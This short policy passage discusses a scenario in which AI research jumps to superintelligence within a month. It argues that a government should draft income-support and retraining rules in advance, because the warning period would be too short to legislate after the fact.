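One of the 25 factors that the Centre for Future Generations considered was a jump from half-automated AI research to superintelligence in less than a month. In this most extreme case, no public indicator would give a legislature enough time to write and pass a support scheme. Anything that takes longer than the likely warning period has to begin based on a forecast, even an uncertain one. The government in the example should therefore draft its rules for income support and retraining now, and can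 leave recruitment to the yearly review.
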